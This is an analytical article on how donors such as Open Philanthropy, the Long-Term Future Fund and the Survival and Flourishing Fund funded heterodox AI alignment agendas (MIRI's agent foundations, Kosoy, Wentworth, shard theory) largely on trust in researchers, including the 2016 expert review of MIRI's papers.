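# Heterodox AI alignment agendas funded on trust in their researchers

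## The research agendas, their funders and two ways of choosing what to fund

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably try to do what their builders intended, even when the systems far outperform those builders at most tasks. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, defined it in roughly these terms for students in its AI fellowship programme. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. A smaller part is theoretical. Its researchers want to understand what a goal or a concept is, or how training produces motives, before anyone has to rely on a very powerful system.

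From 2013 onwards, a few donors funded theoretical research agendas largely because they trusted the researchers. Most of the field did not share these agendas' starting assumptions. The main ones are the agent foundations work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, John Wentworth's natural abstractions, and the shard theory of Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. A research agenda is a linked set of questions and methods that someone pursues over years.

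Donors found such work hard to compare because the systems it concerned did not exist yet, researchers disagreed about which method would make them safe, and there was no accepted way to measure whether a new theorem was progress towards safety. In its 2016 account of a grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy also wrote that few people clearly had the right background to evaluate the research, since its priorities were unusual and it often fell outside any academic subfield. Qualified referees were scarce partly because MIRI chose problems that few others worked on. Its researchers wrote in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* that they had picked problems they thought tractable, focused and uncrowded.

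### The four agendas

MIRI is a nonprofit that started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent its early years mostly writing and speaking about the risks of advanced AI. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI's researchers held that an aligned system requires theory that a misaligned one does not, and they rejected many engineers' assumption that safety can be dealt with as each new kind of system arrives. MIRI (2016) described its research as an attempt to develop that theory early.

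Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda developed alongside MIRI's. A draft of hers was among the five results that MIRI sent to Open Philanthropy in 2016, and she published a statement of the whole agenda in 2018. She is trying to build a mathematical theory of agents and alignment from statistical learning theory, the study of what a learner can be guaranteed to achieve from limited data. Will Petillo, who interviewed her for a series on alignment researchers, introduced the problem by saying that informal talk about "goals" or "understanding" lets everybody join in but reduces disagreements to clashing intuitions. Kosoy rejects the assumption that these words must stay informal, and with it the hope that developers can make AI safe at scale without much more theory.

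Wentworth, an independent researcher, began writing about abstraction around 2019. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the alignment podcast AXRP, he recalled that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as having goals and a picture of its surroundings, although neither appears in their equations. He wants a method for looking at a bacterium, a market or a neural network and recovering its model of the world. His agenda depends on the claim that many different minds learn the same high-level concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, illustrate the claim with a rotating gear. One observer may track its speed and another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom. Wentworth rejects the assumption that an alien mind could divide the world into concepts unrelated to ours.

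Shard theory is the youngest of the four. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) began the essay series *Shard Theory* in July of that year, while Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. The essays are about how values form in people, and whether training forms values in AI systems in a similar way. In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke, gain influence over later decisions. After many such events, the person has a motive, or "shard", that influences their choices around friends but hardly at all elsewhere. Pope and Turner reject the common assumption that a system that learns from reward will end up with the single goal of getting as much reward as possible.

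### Project review and trust-based funding

Project review means having experts judge the proposed work, or its results, on the merits. Trust-based funding means deciding mainly by the researcher's record, reasoning and references, whatever the funder thinks of the plan. Karnofsky (2017), who was then running Open Philanthropy, drew a similar distinction in *Projects, People and Processes*, but with three categories. In his "project-based" giving, the decision-makers evaluate each project themselves. In "process-based" giving, a panel scores applications on fixed criteria and a formula combines the scores, much as the US National Institutes of Health often does. Both are forms of project review, although a panel may also score the applicant's record. His "people-based" giving is trust-based funding.

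Karnofsky thought people-based giving was the best method for a funder seeking rare, large successes. He argued that a donor usually knows less than the grant officer, who knows less than the applicant. If the donor insists on being convinced of each project, officers start to recommend what is easy to justify over what they believe is best. Panels bring in more expertise, but applicants learn to write for the criteria, and the more a panel averages opinions, the less room it leaves for unusual bets. But he knew of no quick and reliable way to evaluate people, and he warned that deference can lead to decisions based on relationships. A funder that backs whoever seems most impressive in general will also tend to fund fields that are already popular.

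A funder can base its trust on past work, on references from people it respects, or on the quality of the applicant's reasoning, and each has its own weakness. Past work is the easiest for an outsider to check. *Hits-Based Giving*, a statement of method published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists the predictive value of past performance among the organisation's most consistent findings. But a strong record in biology or pure mathematics may be a poor guide to someone's alignment research. References provide knowledge that the funder lacks, though in a field this small the referee and the applicant are often friends. A newcomer with neither record nor contacts can be judged only on reasoning. This is the hardest basis to separate from project review, since a funder has to follow an argument in some depth before judging how well the person argues.

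The two methods can disagree, as in this invented example. A mathematician asks for $80,000 to spend a year on a theory of how a machine should treat contradictory instructions. The application contains some half-formed definitions and no experiments or milestones. Five reviewers score the plan 3, 4, 3, 9 and 4 out of ten, an average of 4.6. The panel funds nothing below 7, so it rejects the application. A trust-based funder reads the same application and is no more convinced by the plan than most of the panel was. She then learns that the applicant once solved a hard problem in another field, and two researchers she rates highly vouch for him. After a long conversation in which he points out the weakest step in his own argument before she does, she decides to fund him. If a stranger with no record then submits a tidy plan, the panel may well fund it while she declines.

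Reviewers can also disagree because they are answering different questions. Result-level review judges whether a piece of work is correct and new, while agenda-level review judges whether the whole direction will help with alignment. A logician can check a proof without having any opinion about AI risk, and an alignment researcher can find a direction promising but its latest paper weak. Open Philanthropy separated the two questions when it reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016. Its technical advisors assessed both relevance and progress, while the outside academics were there to help assess progress. Acceptance by a journal is therefore good evidence that a result is correct and new, but rather weak evidence that the agenda behind it will help with alignment.

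### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and said it had directed more than $4 billion by then (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Karnofsky described a rule of thumb that Open Philanthropy's leaders were trying out for each grant officer's portfolio. They wanted to understand and be excited about at least half of it, to see how another 40% might be exciting with more context, and to defer entirely to the officer on the last 10%, so long as the possible harm was manageable.

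The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a committee that used donated money to make grants, many of them small and to individuals. It started in 2017 and closed in August 2026. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal recalls that when she joined in 2020, five managers were handling about 50 applications in each of three rounds a year. Most managers had other jobs by design, in research or in running organisations. Caleb Parikh explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the fund relied on the judgement of people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it paid for. He declined to pass the name to a new team because he thought the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement.

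The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money that comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to SFF's published totals, its rounds have grown from about $2 million in late 2019 to $34.33 million in recommendations in 2025. Tallinn appoints "recommenders" instead of picking each grant himself, and software turns their opinions into a list of amounts.

In the procedure SFF (2023) describes, each recommender enters how valuable additional money would be for every application. The first $50,000 might be worth a great deal and the next $50,000 much less. The algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn and allocates money on behalf of each to whatever that person values most at the margin. The recommenders meet, argue and revise their numbers. The funder enters figures for how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts. The process is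 designed to favour applications that excite at least one recommender over those that everybody finds acceptable. The invented mathematician, with one 9 among his low scores, would have a much better chance here than with the panel.

In the 2025 round, three recommenders on one track accounted for almost all of the $1,014,000 that SFF (2025) recommended for PIBBSS, a research organisation that draws on the study of biological and social systems. Their share was $1,002,000, most of it as a pledge to match outside donations, while the six recommenders on the main track accounted for $12,000. When SFF simulated a "mean" recommender by averaging everyone's inputs, the simulated allocation to PIBBSS was zero. Two of the six on the main track, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, came from MIRI, so Tallinn was by then relying partly on the judgement of people from a heterodox organisation.

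SFF's method is based on trust at only one level. Tallinn defers to the recommenders, but they are free to judge an application by its plan, its author or both. Lack of time may lead them to judge by the author. A former recommender complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the organisers allowed one hour to take a first look at some 150 to 200 applications and score each from 0 to 4. In about twenty seconds per application, a recommender could recognise a name but could hardly assess a piece of mathematics.

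### Unusual to whom, and refused by whom

A heterodox agenda is one whose assumptions most researchers in the field do not share when a funder pays for it. Whether the label fits depends on the date and on which group of researchers is meant. When Kosoy published her agenda in 2018, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not exist. The institute now includes learning theory among the research areas of its Alignment Project, as AISI's *Learning Theory* sets out, though that heading is much broader than Kosoy's programme and is not an endorsement of it. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that machine-learning researchers had been studying whether different networks learn the same features since at least 2014, under names such as "convergent learning", with mixed results. Wentworth's question was therefore an ordinary one in machine learning, although his approach to it was unusual.

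Among alignment theorists, the same people were closer to teachers than outsiders. MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, had a "Team Shard" under Wentworth, and David Udell wrote *Shard Theory: An Overview* as part of its work, with comments from Pope and Turner. Kosoy lectured on her agenda to her own MATS scholars in the winter of 2024. Panels of machine-learning professors and MATS mentors could easily have reached opposite verdicts from each other on any of the four agendas.

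The claim that project review would have rejected these agendas is too vague to be true or false unless it specifies the reviewers, their criteria, the date and the amount of money. Reviewers who ask only whether the proofs are correct and new may pass work that others would refuse as irrelevant to alignment. Coefficient Giving's present criteria include clear goals and "legible outputs", and a theorist who is still looking for the right definitions could fail on those while meeting the organisation's standard for past work. The date determines what evidence reviewers had, which might be a few blog posts for a first grant and several years of results for a renewal. The amount matters because reviewers with doubts may reduce a grant rather than refuse it. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about agent foundations after its 2016 review, so it decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million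 a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead.

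## What the Long-Term Future Fund wrote when it backed independent researchers

The LTFF paid for work on natural abstractions, the learning-theoretic agenda and shard theory, and for several years its managers published their reasons in payout reports, often at some length and in the first person. They distinguished their "inside view", meaning their own opinion of whether the research would help with alignment, from the "outside view", which covered the applicant's record and what other people thought of the work. For many of these grants, readers can therefore see whether the manager liked the plan or mainly trusted the researcher.

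### John Wentworth

Wentworth received his first grant, $30,000, in November 2019, to build a theory of abstraction and check it against real-world systems as he went. Oliver Habryka, the manager who wrote up all fifteen grants in that round, explained this one in two sentences. Wentworth had attended MIRI's summer programme, where he proposed research directions that excited researchers there, and several alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials. Habryka wrote that one of the main reasons for the grant was the replies Wentworth got from top researchers to the ideas he was posting on the AI Alignment Forum, a public site for technical discussion.

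Habryka gave no opinion on the theory itself, though he may well have had one, since he explained that the fund had been short of time and the write-ups were briefer than usual. In the same round, the fund gave Daniel Demski $30,000 for work on agent foundations, on much the same grounds: MIRI's summer programmes and testimonials from people he had worked with there. This time Habryka quoted the plan, which was to start from standard axioms of rational choice, apply them separately in each possible world, combine the resulting preferences and derive the agent's beliefs from them. Demski hoped to show that the argument would work with fewer axioms.

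By spring 2021 Wentworth had a narrower project, and the fund gave him $35,000 to develop tools for testing whether many minds learn the same concepts. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score, a fifth scored it lower and the sixth did not score it. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager who worked at MIRI, wrote the explanation of the grant.

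Hubinger first assessed the plan, which he found very exciting on his inside view. He thought a better understanding of abstraction would help researchers work out what happens inside AI models. The project also built on "Alignment By Default", his favourite of Wentworth's essays, in which Wentworth argued that a trained model might well learn the concepts people use and so turn out aligned without special effort. Hubinger did not expect the project to change his mind much about that possibility, but he considered the question highly relevant to strategy.

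Hubinger also wrote that he would have supported Wentworth even if the current work had not excited him. Wentworth had already done a lot of good work, and Hubinger thought researchers with such a record should have "a sort of tenure", so that they feel comfortable pursuing ideas that others do not find exciting. His last reason was that he and two MIRI colleagues, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, thought highly of Wentworth's work. He thought MIRI researchers were a good reference class for judging agent foundations.

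The tenure argument explicitly supports funding based on trust, but Hubinger did not need it here because he liked the plan and would presumably have approved it in a project review. The managers' scores do not show how many of them also liked the plan, because a manager could give the top score for the person, the plan or both.

Hubinger relied on the argument more heavily in a much smaller grant from the same round. David Reber asked for $3,273 to build a working demonstration of a cautious AI agent that Michael Cohen and colleagues had described in theory. Hubinger suspected that the agent's guarantees would not hold in deep learning, because developers cannot closely control what kind of agent their training produces. He recommended the grant anyway. His first reason was that Cohen had a good record and would be working with Reber. A few months later, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and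 colleagues, 2021) reported that Reber had left the project and that the fund was paying James Bernardi $28,320, more than eight times as much, to take it on. Hubinger wrote that he preferred to let Cohen choose his own collaborators. The fund had thus extended its trust in Cohen to both Reber and Bernardi.

The managers also funded people other than heterodox theorists on trust. Hubinger backed a $10,000 competition for better measures of happiness because he trusted the record of its organiser, the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, although he called his own case for the project weak. (Hendrycks later decided not to run it.) In another case, Hubinger recommended $2,491 for Marc-Everin Carauleanu largely because he liked the plan to study how altruism evolved, although none of the managers knew Carauleanu well.

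Wentworth's later grants were larger, and the managers explained them less. The *Long Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations* include $50,000 for him from a private funder, with a link to what the managers had already written about his work. In September 2022 the fund gave him $180,000 for a year's research on applications of natural abstraction. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, gave that grant one line in a table. The fund gave him another $200,000 in July 2023, which Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, did not discuss among their highlighted grants. These two grants make up $380,000 of the $445,000 that Wentworth received from the fund itself up to 2023, so the published reasons cover about 15% of the money. By 2022 the managers may have examined his results closely, or they may simply have continued his funding.

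### Vanessa Kosoy

In November 2020 the fund gave Kosoy $100,000 for her learning-theoretic agenda, the largest grant in that application round. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) that he did not fully understand the agenda and had relied mainly on references from researchers at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and from a few independent researchers. Almost all of them thought the agenda was worth pursuing and wanted Kosoy to get the money, though not all considered it the most promising direction in the field.

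Habryka had some evidence of his own. He knew her work on quantilization, a way of limiting how hard an AI system optimises, and on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers goals from behaviour. He had also read many of her critiques of other people's research. Although he had not fully understood her agenda, he was more excited about this grant than about any other he was making in the round, and wrote that her research seemed to go to the heart of the technical problem.

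Habryka's referees, however, had told him something about Kosoy's plan as well as about Kosoy. In effect, they had reviewed the project informally, without fixed criteria or published scores, and Habryka trusted their conclusion. A formal panel of the same people would probably have funded Kosoy too. It is unclear from Habryka's account what computer scientists outside alignment would have decided.

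The fund awarded Kosoy another $100,000 in April 2023 to cover half of a two-year stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. Bergal and colleagues published Habryka's reasons, which had hardly changed. He still relied mainly on other people to judge the quality of her work, which was technically dense, and he had found nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply. He again cited good references, along with online comments of hers that suggested a deep understanding of the alignment problem. He guessed that her research would expose confusions in how people expect machine intelligence to work, but he was deferring to others so heavily that he did not much trust his own predictions.

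When a grant comes up for renewal, a funder can normally start to rely less on trust and more on results. More than two years after the first grant, Habryka still depended on other people's judgment of the results. MIRI's payment of half the stipend is somewhat better evidence than a reference, since it cost MIRI money, but MIRI researchers had also been among the referees in 2020.

### Alex Turner and his collaborators

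Turner's first grant, in spring 2019, funded a research direction that the manager responsible for the grant thought would probably fail. Turner was then a doctoral student in computer science working on impact measures, which penalise an AI agent for changing its surroundings too much. His application gave the example of a paperclip-making machine that, with a good impact measure, would make a few thousand paperclips and stop.

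In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), Habryka wrote that work like Turner's was very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems, and that various other researchers agreed. But he admired how Turner worked. Turner had publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, asked for feedback early, and started on open problems long before he finished studying the background.

Habryka also spoke to researchers he trusted who were excited about impact measures. He wrote that without their endorsement he would probably not have recommended Turner's grant, or at least not one of $30,000, because he would have worried that it would draw attention away from better approaches and bring dubious philosophical assumptions into the field. He described himself as "mostly deferring" to such people because he did not spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view.

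Two more grants of $30,000 followed. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) lists one for research on when and why AI designs would seek power over their environment. The fund reprinted Habryka's reasons for that grant in its 2021 report. He had followed Turner's work closely, liked its quality, and praised the care Turner took in explaining his ideas. He was still sceptical of impact measures but had become more open to them. He would also generally rather fund a promising approach that many people doubt than one already known to be good, because other people will probably pursue the latter anyway. When Turner applied again in 2021, Habryka did little investigation because he had already evaluated two similar applications in much more detail.

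By 2023 Turner had moved on to shard theory and interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In March the fund gave $115,411 to a five-person team he led to work on steering vectors, which researchers add to a network's internal activity to change its behaviour. In April it approved a $220,000 stipend for Turner to spend a year on shard theory and on interpretability in systems trained by reinforcement learning. Habryka again disagreed with most of Turner's chosen directions and was not very excited about shard theory, but he still ranked the grants to Turner as probably among the fund's best in recent years.

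Habryka explained that Turner's work had produced more interesting insights than he had expected from approaches he thought fruitless. He thought a funder should especially encourage work that shows the funder to have been at least partly wrong. This trust differed from that of 2019, because Habryka had by then read years of Turner's output and was judging its quality for himself, though he still had doubts about where it led. He regretted the formal, academic presentation of Turner's theorems on power-seeking, because it had led people to overestimate what the theorems proved. He did like the plan's work on steering vectors, which he considered an obvious thing to try, and he wanted many more people to work on them.

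Turner's record also affected the size of his grant. The fund usually started stipends at about 70% of what the person could earn in industry. In *Alexander Turner*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's short account of the same grant, the grantmaking team acknowledged that $220,000 was on the high side and justified it by his earning potential and the quality of his previous research. They also mentioned his mentoring of other researchers.

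Several people around Turner also received grants. David Udell got $100,000 in October 2022 for a year of work with Team Shard, and Logan Smith got $40,000 in September 2022 for six months of research on how reward schedules shape a system's values. The fund's managers published no reasons for either grant at the time. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that Smith had received $40,000 every six months for two years. The fund kept supporting him as he moved from language-model tools and shard theory to sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a network's activity into parts that people can interpret.

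Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn finished blog posts on steering and on a maze-solving network into academic papers, with help from outside writers. The fund's managers could assess completed research, so this was much closer to a project review than to a bet on two people. They thought the research was good and wanted academics to criticise it, but they worried that better control of models might also speed up AI development.

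### The grants and their stated reasons

| Grantee | Date | Sum | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | November 2019 | $30,000 | Testimonials and engagement from top researchers |
| Wentworth | Spring 2021 | $35,000 | Exciting plan, past work, support from MIRI researchers |
| Wentworth | December 2021 | $50,000 (private funder) | Link to earlier reasons |
| Wentworth | September 2022 | $180,000 | None in the payout report |
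| Wentworth | July 2023 | $200,000 | None in the payout report |
| Kosoy | November 2020 | $100,000 | References from MIRI, Oxford and independent researchers |
| Kosoy | April 2023 | $100,000 | References and her online comments |
| Turner | Spring 2019 | $30,000 | His way of working and the endorsement of trusted researchers |
| Turner | September 2020 | $30,000 | Quality of his work and positive feedback from others |
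| Turner | Spring 2021 | $30,000 | Continued good output and references |
| Turner | 2022 | $31,500 | Much the same as for his other grants |
| Turner's team | March 2023 | $115,411 | Much the same, plus interest in steering vectors |
| Turner | April 2023 | $220,000 | Better insights than the manager had expected |
| Smith | September 2022 | $40,000 | None in the payout report |
| Udell | October 2022 | $100,000 | None in the payout report |
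| Thiergart and MacDiarmid | 2023–24 | $40,000 | Quality of the finished research and the value of academic criticism |

EA Funds' *Grants Database*, the public list kept by the LTFF's parent organisation, covers 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025 across its funds. In the payout reports, the managers' explanations and the summary table give the same sums for Turner's and Kosoy's 2023 grants. The dates are less reliable, as the payout report puts the $220,000 decision in April 2023, while the AI Risk Mitigation Fund dates the award to January. Habryka's 2023 list of Turner's previous grants leaves out the first one, from 2019.

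### Referees from the same circle

Most of these grants depended on references, and the referees belonged to largely the same small community as the applicants. Wentworth and Daniel Demski had both impressed MIRI researchers at MIRI's summer programmes. In 2021, Hubinger cited three people who thought well of Wentworth, but he was one of the three and the other two were his colleagues, so his outside view partly double-counted his inside view.

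In the 2019 round, the manager Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers. He disclosed that he had founded a software company with one of them, Anand Srinivasan. Zhu's safeguard was to have MIRI researchers assess the quality of all three people's work. MIRI received $50,000 from the fund in the same round. By 2023 Wentworth was also acting as a referee. His strong reference helped persuade another manager to recommend $167,480 for a team that had come out of MATS, where Wentworth was a mentor.

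In a 2020 survey, some donors to the Long-Term Future Fund asked how its managers dealt with conflicts of interest, and the fund reported that EA Funds was planning stricter rules for grants to managers' personal acquaintances. Managers did withdraw from some decisions. Hubinger, for example, did not vote on Adam Shimi, whom he was mentoring for about an hour a week. But rules of this kind cover friendship and employment, not cases where a referee shares the applicant's unusual assumptions.

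Hubinger's answer, that MIRI researchers are the right people to judge agent foundations, is good but incomplete. Few others had read the work, and specialists review each other in every academic field. Open Philanthropy had run into the same shortage of qualified reviewers in 2016. MIRI researchers were well placed to judge whether Wentworth was doing good agent foundations research, but not to settle whether such research would help with alignment, because they had staked their careers on it.

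The referees did not all agree, however. In 2019 Habryka spoke to some researchers who shared his doubts about Turner's direction and others who were excited by it. At least three of the four top scores for Wentworth came from managers other than Hubinger, and Nate Soares of MIRI later criticised Wentworth's work. Consulting a wider range of people might still have helped. For a $17,000 biosecurity grant, one manager asked an academic in the field for frank feedback and then checked the reasoning with a researcher outside academia. When they explained the grants to Wentworth, Kosoy and Turner, the managers mentioned no references from mathematicians or machine-learning academics outside the alignment community, who could at least have checked the results.

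### What the published reasons leave out

The reports are candid by the standards of grantmaking. Habryka wrote in 2019 that he was trying to give the real reasons for his decisions, even when another argument would have been easier to defend publicly. The reports also contain a manager's admission that he did not understand Kosoy's agenda, which he is unlikely to have included if he only wanted to look careful.

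The manager who was keenest on a grant usually wrote the explanation, so the views of less enthusiastic colleagues seldom appear. This matters because, as Zhang and colleagues explained, the fund leaned towards approving an application when one manager was very excited and the rest were more neutral. The managers did not publish their private discussions or the references themselves. They also showed each report to the grantee before publication, which may have softened some criticism.

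Fund managers wrote their explanations after deciding, sometimes long after. When Habryka explained Turner's grants together in 2023, he already knew he liked the results. His 2019 report supports his later explanation, since it contains the same mixture of doubt about the research direction and confidence in Turner himself. There is no similar earlier document for checking the explanations of Wentworth's two largest grants.

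Public reports became optional for grantees in 2021. Of the 327 grants in the 2023 report, about fifteen have a full explanation. Another 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report on them publicly. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and 19.3% over the following eleven months. It published some hypothetical examples of narrow rejections, but its payout reports do not describe real ones. If the fund rejected a theorist in those years who had an equally strange agenda but no friends at MIRI, there is no public account of why.

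## The 2016 expert review of MIRI's papers and the grants that followed

Open Philanthropy published many of the reviews it commissioned of MIRI's work in 2016 and explained how much it decided to give and why, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund kept its referees' comments private. The 2016 episode comes closer than any other to showing what a project review would have decided about a heterodox agenda. The reviewers were mostly unimpressed, but Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, and a much larger grant a year later.

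### How Open Philanthropy set up the review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five. It wanted the selection to favour work by newer staff, to see what an extra hire might contribute. This also avoided older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, a technical advisor on the review. All five belonged to the part of agent foundations that MIRI called "highly reliable agent design".

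Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to statements that logic already settles but nobody has had time to work out. They were Kosoy's draft "Optimal Predictors", the papers "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", and an unpublished result called logical induction. The other paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that reasons about its own proofs.

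The technical advisors were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all AI researchers who also worked on safety. Each of the four written papers was reviewed by two of them. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. It got two outside reviews of each written paper except Fallenstein and Kumar's, which got one because so few people had the right background. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and had asked for confidentiality, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed it, after an in-person presentation.

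The outside reviewers were asked on a form how hard it would be for somebody else to get similar results, with suggested answers such as a month's work for a graduate student. The advisors had to say whether the problem was a real obstacle to safe AI and how the work compared with other approaches. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, including many conversations with MIRI staff. Finally, Dewey, Karnofsky, the four advisors and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, met for a day to discuss what they had learned.

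### What the reviewers thought of the papers

Overall, the reviewers considered the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to the advisors, Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed papers, taken together, to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisors thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time. MIRI had not chosen the papers to represent its whole output, but the result was still poor for work it had put forward as noteworthy.

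Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews, which Open Philanthropy did not publish. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers the other three written papers.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did best. It considers a program that may install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version must be able to do the same for its own successor. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult. A consistent logical system of any real strength cannot prove its own consistency, so a program using such a system cannot fully verify a successor that uses the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar worked around this by having each version rely on slightly weaker assumptions than the one before. A program that can check *n* generations of updates installs one that can check *n*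 − 1, and so on. The assumptions are that *n* enormous infinite sets exist. The two researchers implemented the scheme in HOL, a logic used in proof-checking software.

The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results an important milestone and the paper exceptionally well written, but pointed out that nobody had tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

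The two advisors were much less sure that the paper mattered. One thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This advisor expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and thought that a system that did prove theorems would have easier ways around the obstacle. The other advisor rated the paper about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed.

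"Inductive Coherence" addresses questions such as the probability that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7. Classical probability theory allows only the answers 0 and 1, because the digit is already fixed, but somebody who cannot compute it would sensibly say one in ten. Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors described an algorithm that takes a mathematical statement *f* and a number *n* and returns an estimate *M(n, f)*. As *n* grows, the estimates approach limits that obey the laws of probability. For example, a contradiction gets 0, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive statements is true is the sum of their probabilities. The estimates must also behave well along sequences of statements in which each implies the next.

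One outside reviewer thought the theorems were probably correct but saw no reason to care about these particular properties. The algorithm's running time is double-exponential in *n*, and someone who stops it early probably cannot tell how far the estimate is from its limit. After a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers, the same reviewer thought the researchers were smart but had no real feel for computer science. The advisor whose review Open Philanthropy published objected that a system could satisfy the definition and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. The advisor also thought they had very possibly misjudged the result.

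"Asymptotic Convergence" got the worst reviews. In it, a forecaster has to predict the answers to a series of computations, and the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One outside reviewer gave an example. If answer *n* arrives only after *e^n* further steps, then by the millionth step the forecaster has seen just 13 answers, far too few to tell which of its expert advisers to follow. Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor therefore assumed that one of the experts always makes the best prediction possible given the evidence so far, and presented an algorithm whose losses approach that expert's in the long run.

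The reviewer who gave the example found several gaps in the proof of a lemma on which the main theorem depends, but suspected that the proof could be fixed with considerable effort. They thought it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a theory of what to do when computing power is scarce. They guessed that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, while the second outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student could do so in a day or two. The estimates differ by a factor of about ten, which suggests that the "one to three years" estimate for the whole set was very rough.

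The advisors generally did not believe that solving the problems in MIRI's research agenda would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. Some thought solutions would be helpful but hard to reach. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might support, and called this conclusion particularly tentative.

### MIRI's predictions and its reply

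In the post announcing the grant, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative. Soares, then its executive director, thought the criticisms were reasonable on the whole. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016), he conceded that the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" was a bit lax, and Taylor published clarifications. Soares also agreed with nearly all of the review whose writer had estimated that the paper would take a student a day or two.

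Soares caught one mistake by the reviewer who found the gaps. The reviewer had asked why the researchers did not use a standard method that weights each expert by past performance. Soares replied that the paper already contained an example designed to make that method fail.

Soares's main defence was that neither of the two Garrabrant papers was supposed to be very interesting alone, and he had counted them as a single result. "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to respect logical relations between statements, and "Asymptotic Convergence" gives a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit has appeared in π so far. MIRI was surprised to find that the simplest methods for these two tasks did not fit together. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, a method for assigning steadily better probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone proves them.

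Before sending out the papers, Beckstead had asked Soares to predict the reactions. Soares gave these odds for the outside reviewers:

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% | 65% | 10% | Praised |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Negative, with gaps in the proof |
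| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

He got the general tone right but was wrong about the paper that reviewers liked best. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if they found serious technical flaws.

Open Philanthropy reported a stronger prediction. By its account, MIRI said in advance that the reviewers were relatively unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is right, the reviews provide hardly any evidence about MIRI's progress. For example, if reviewers are unimpressed nine times in ten whether or not there is real progress, a funder who hears that they were unimpressed has no reason to change its mind.

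Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, had given a reason to expect this in an email that Soares published with his reply. He thought the techniques people would eventually use in safe AI systems would have very simple cores, and that any reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would look at one and think they could have come up with it. He saw MIRI's difficult proofs as signs that its researchers were still confused about a subject.

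Yudkowsky's argument is partly a fair point about expertise. The reviewers were estimating how long it would take to prove a result after somebody had posed the problem, and MIRI thought that posing it was most of the achievement. But the argument also makes it hard for any review to count against MIRI, because an easy proof could still be a deep insight and a hard one could be honest exploration. Beckstead had invited Soares to name a better test if he thought the exercise was a waste of time. Soares's published answer contains predictions but no alternative test.

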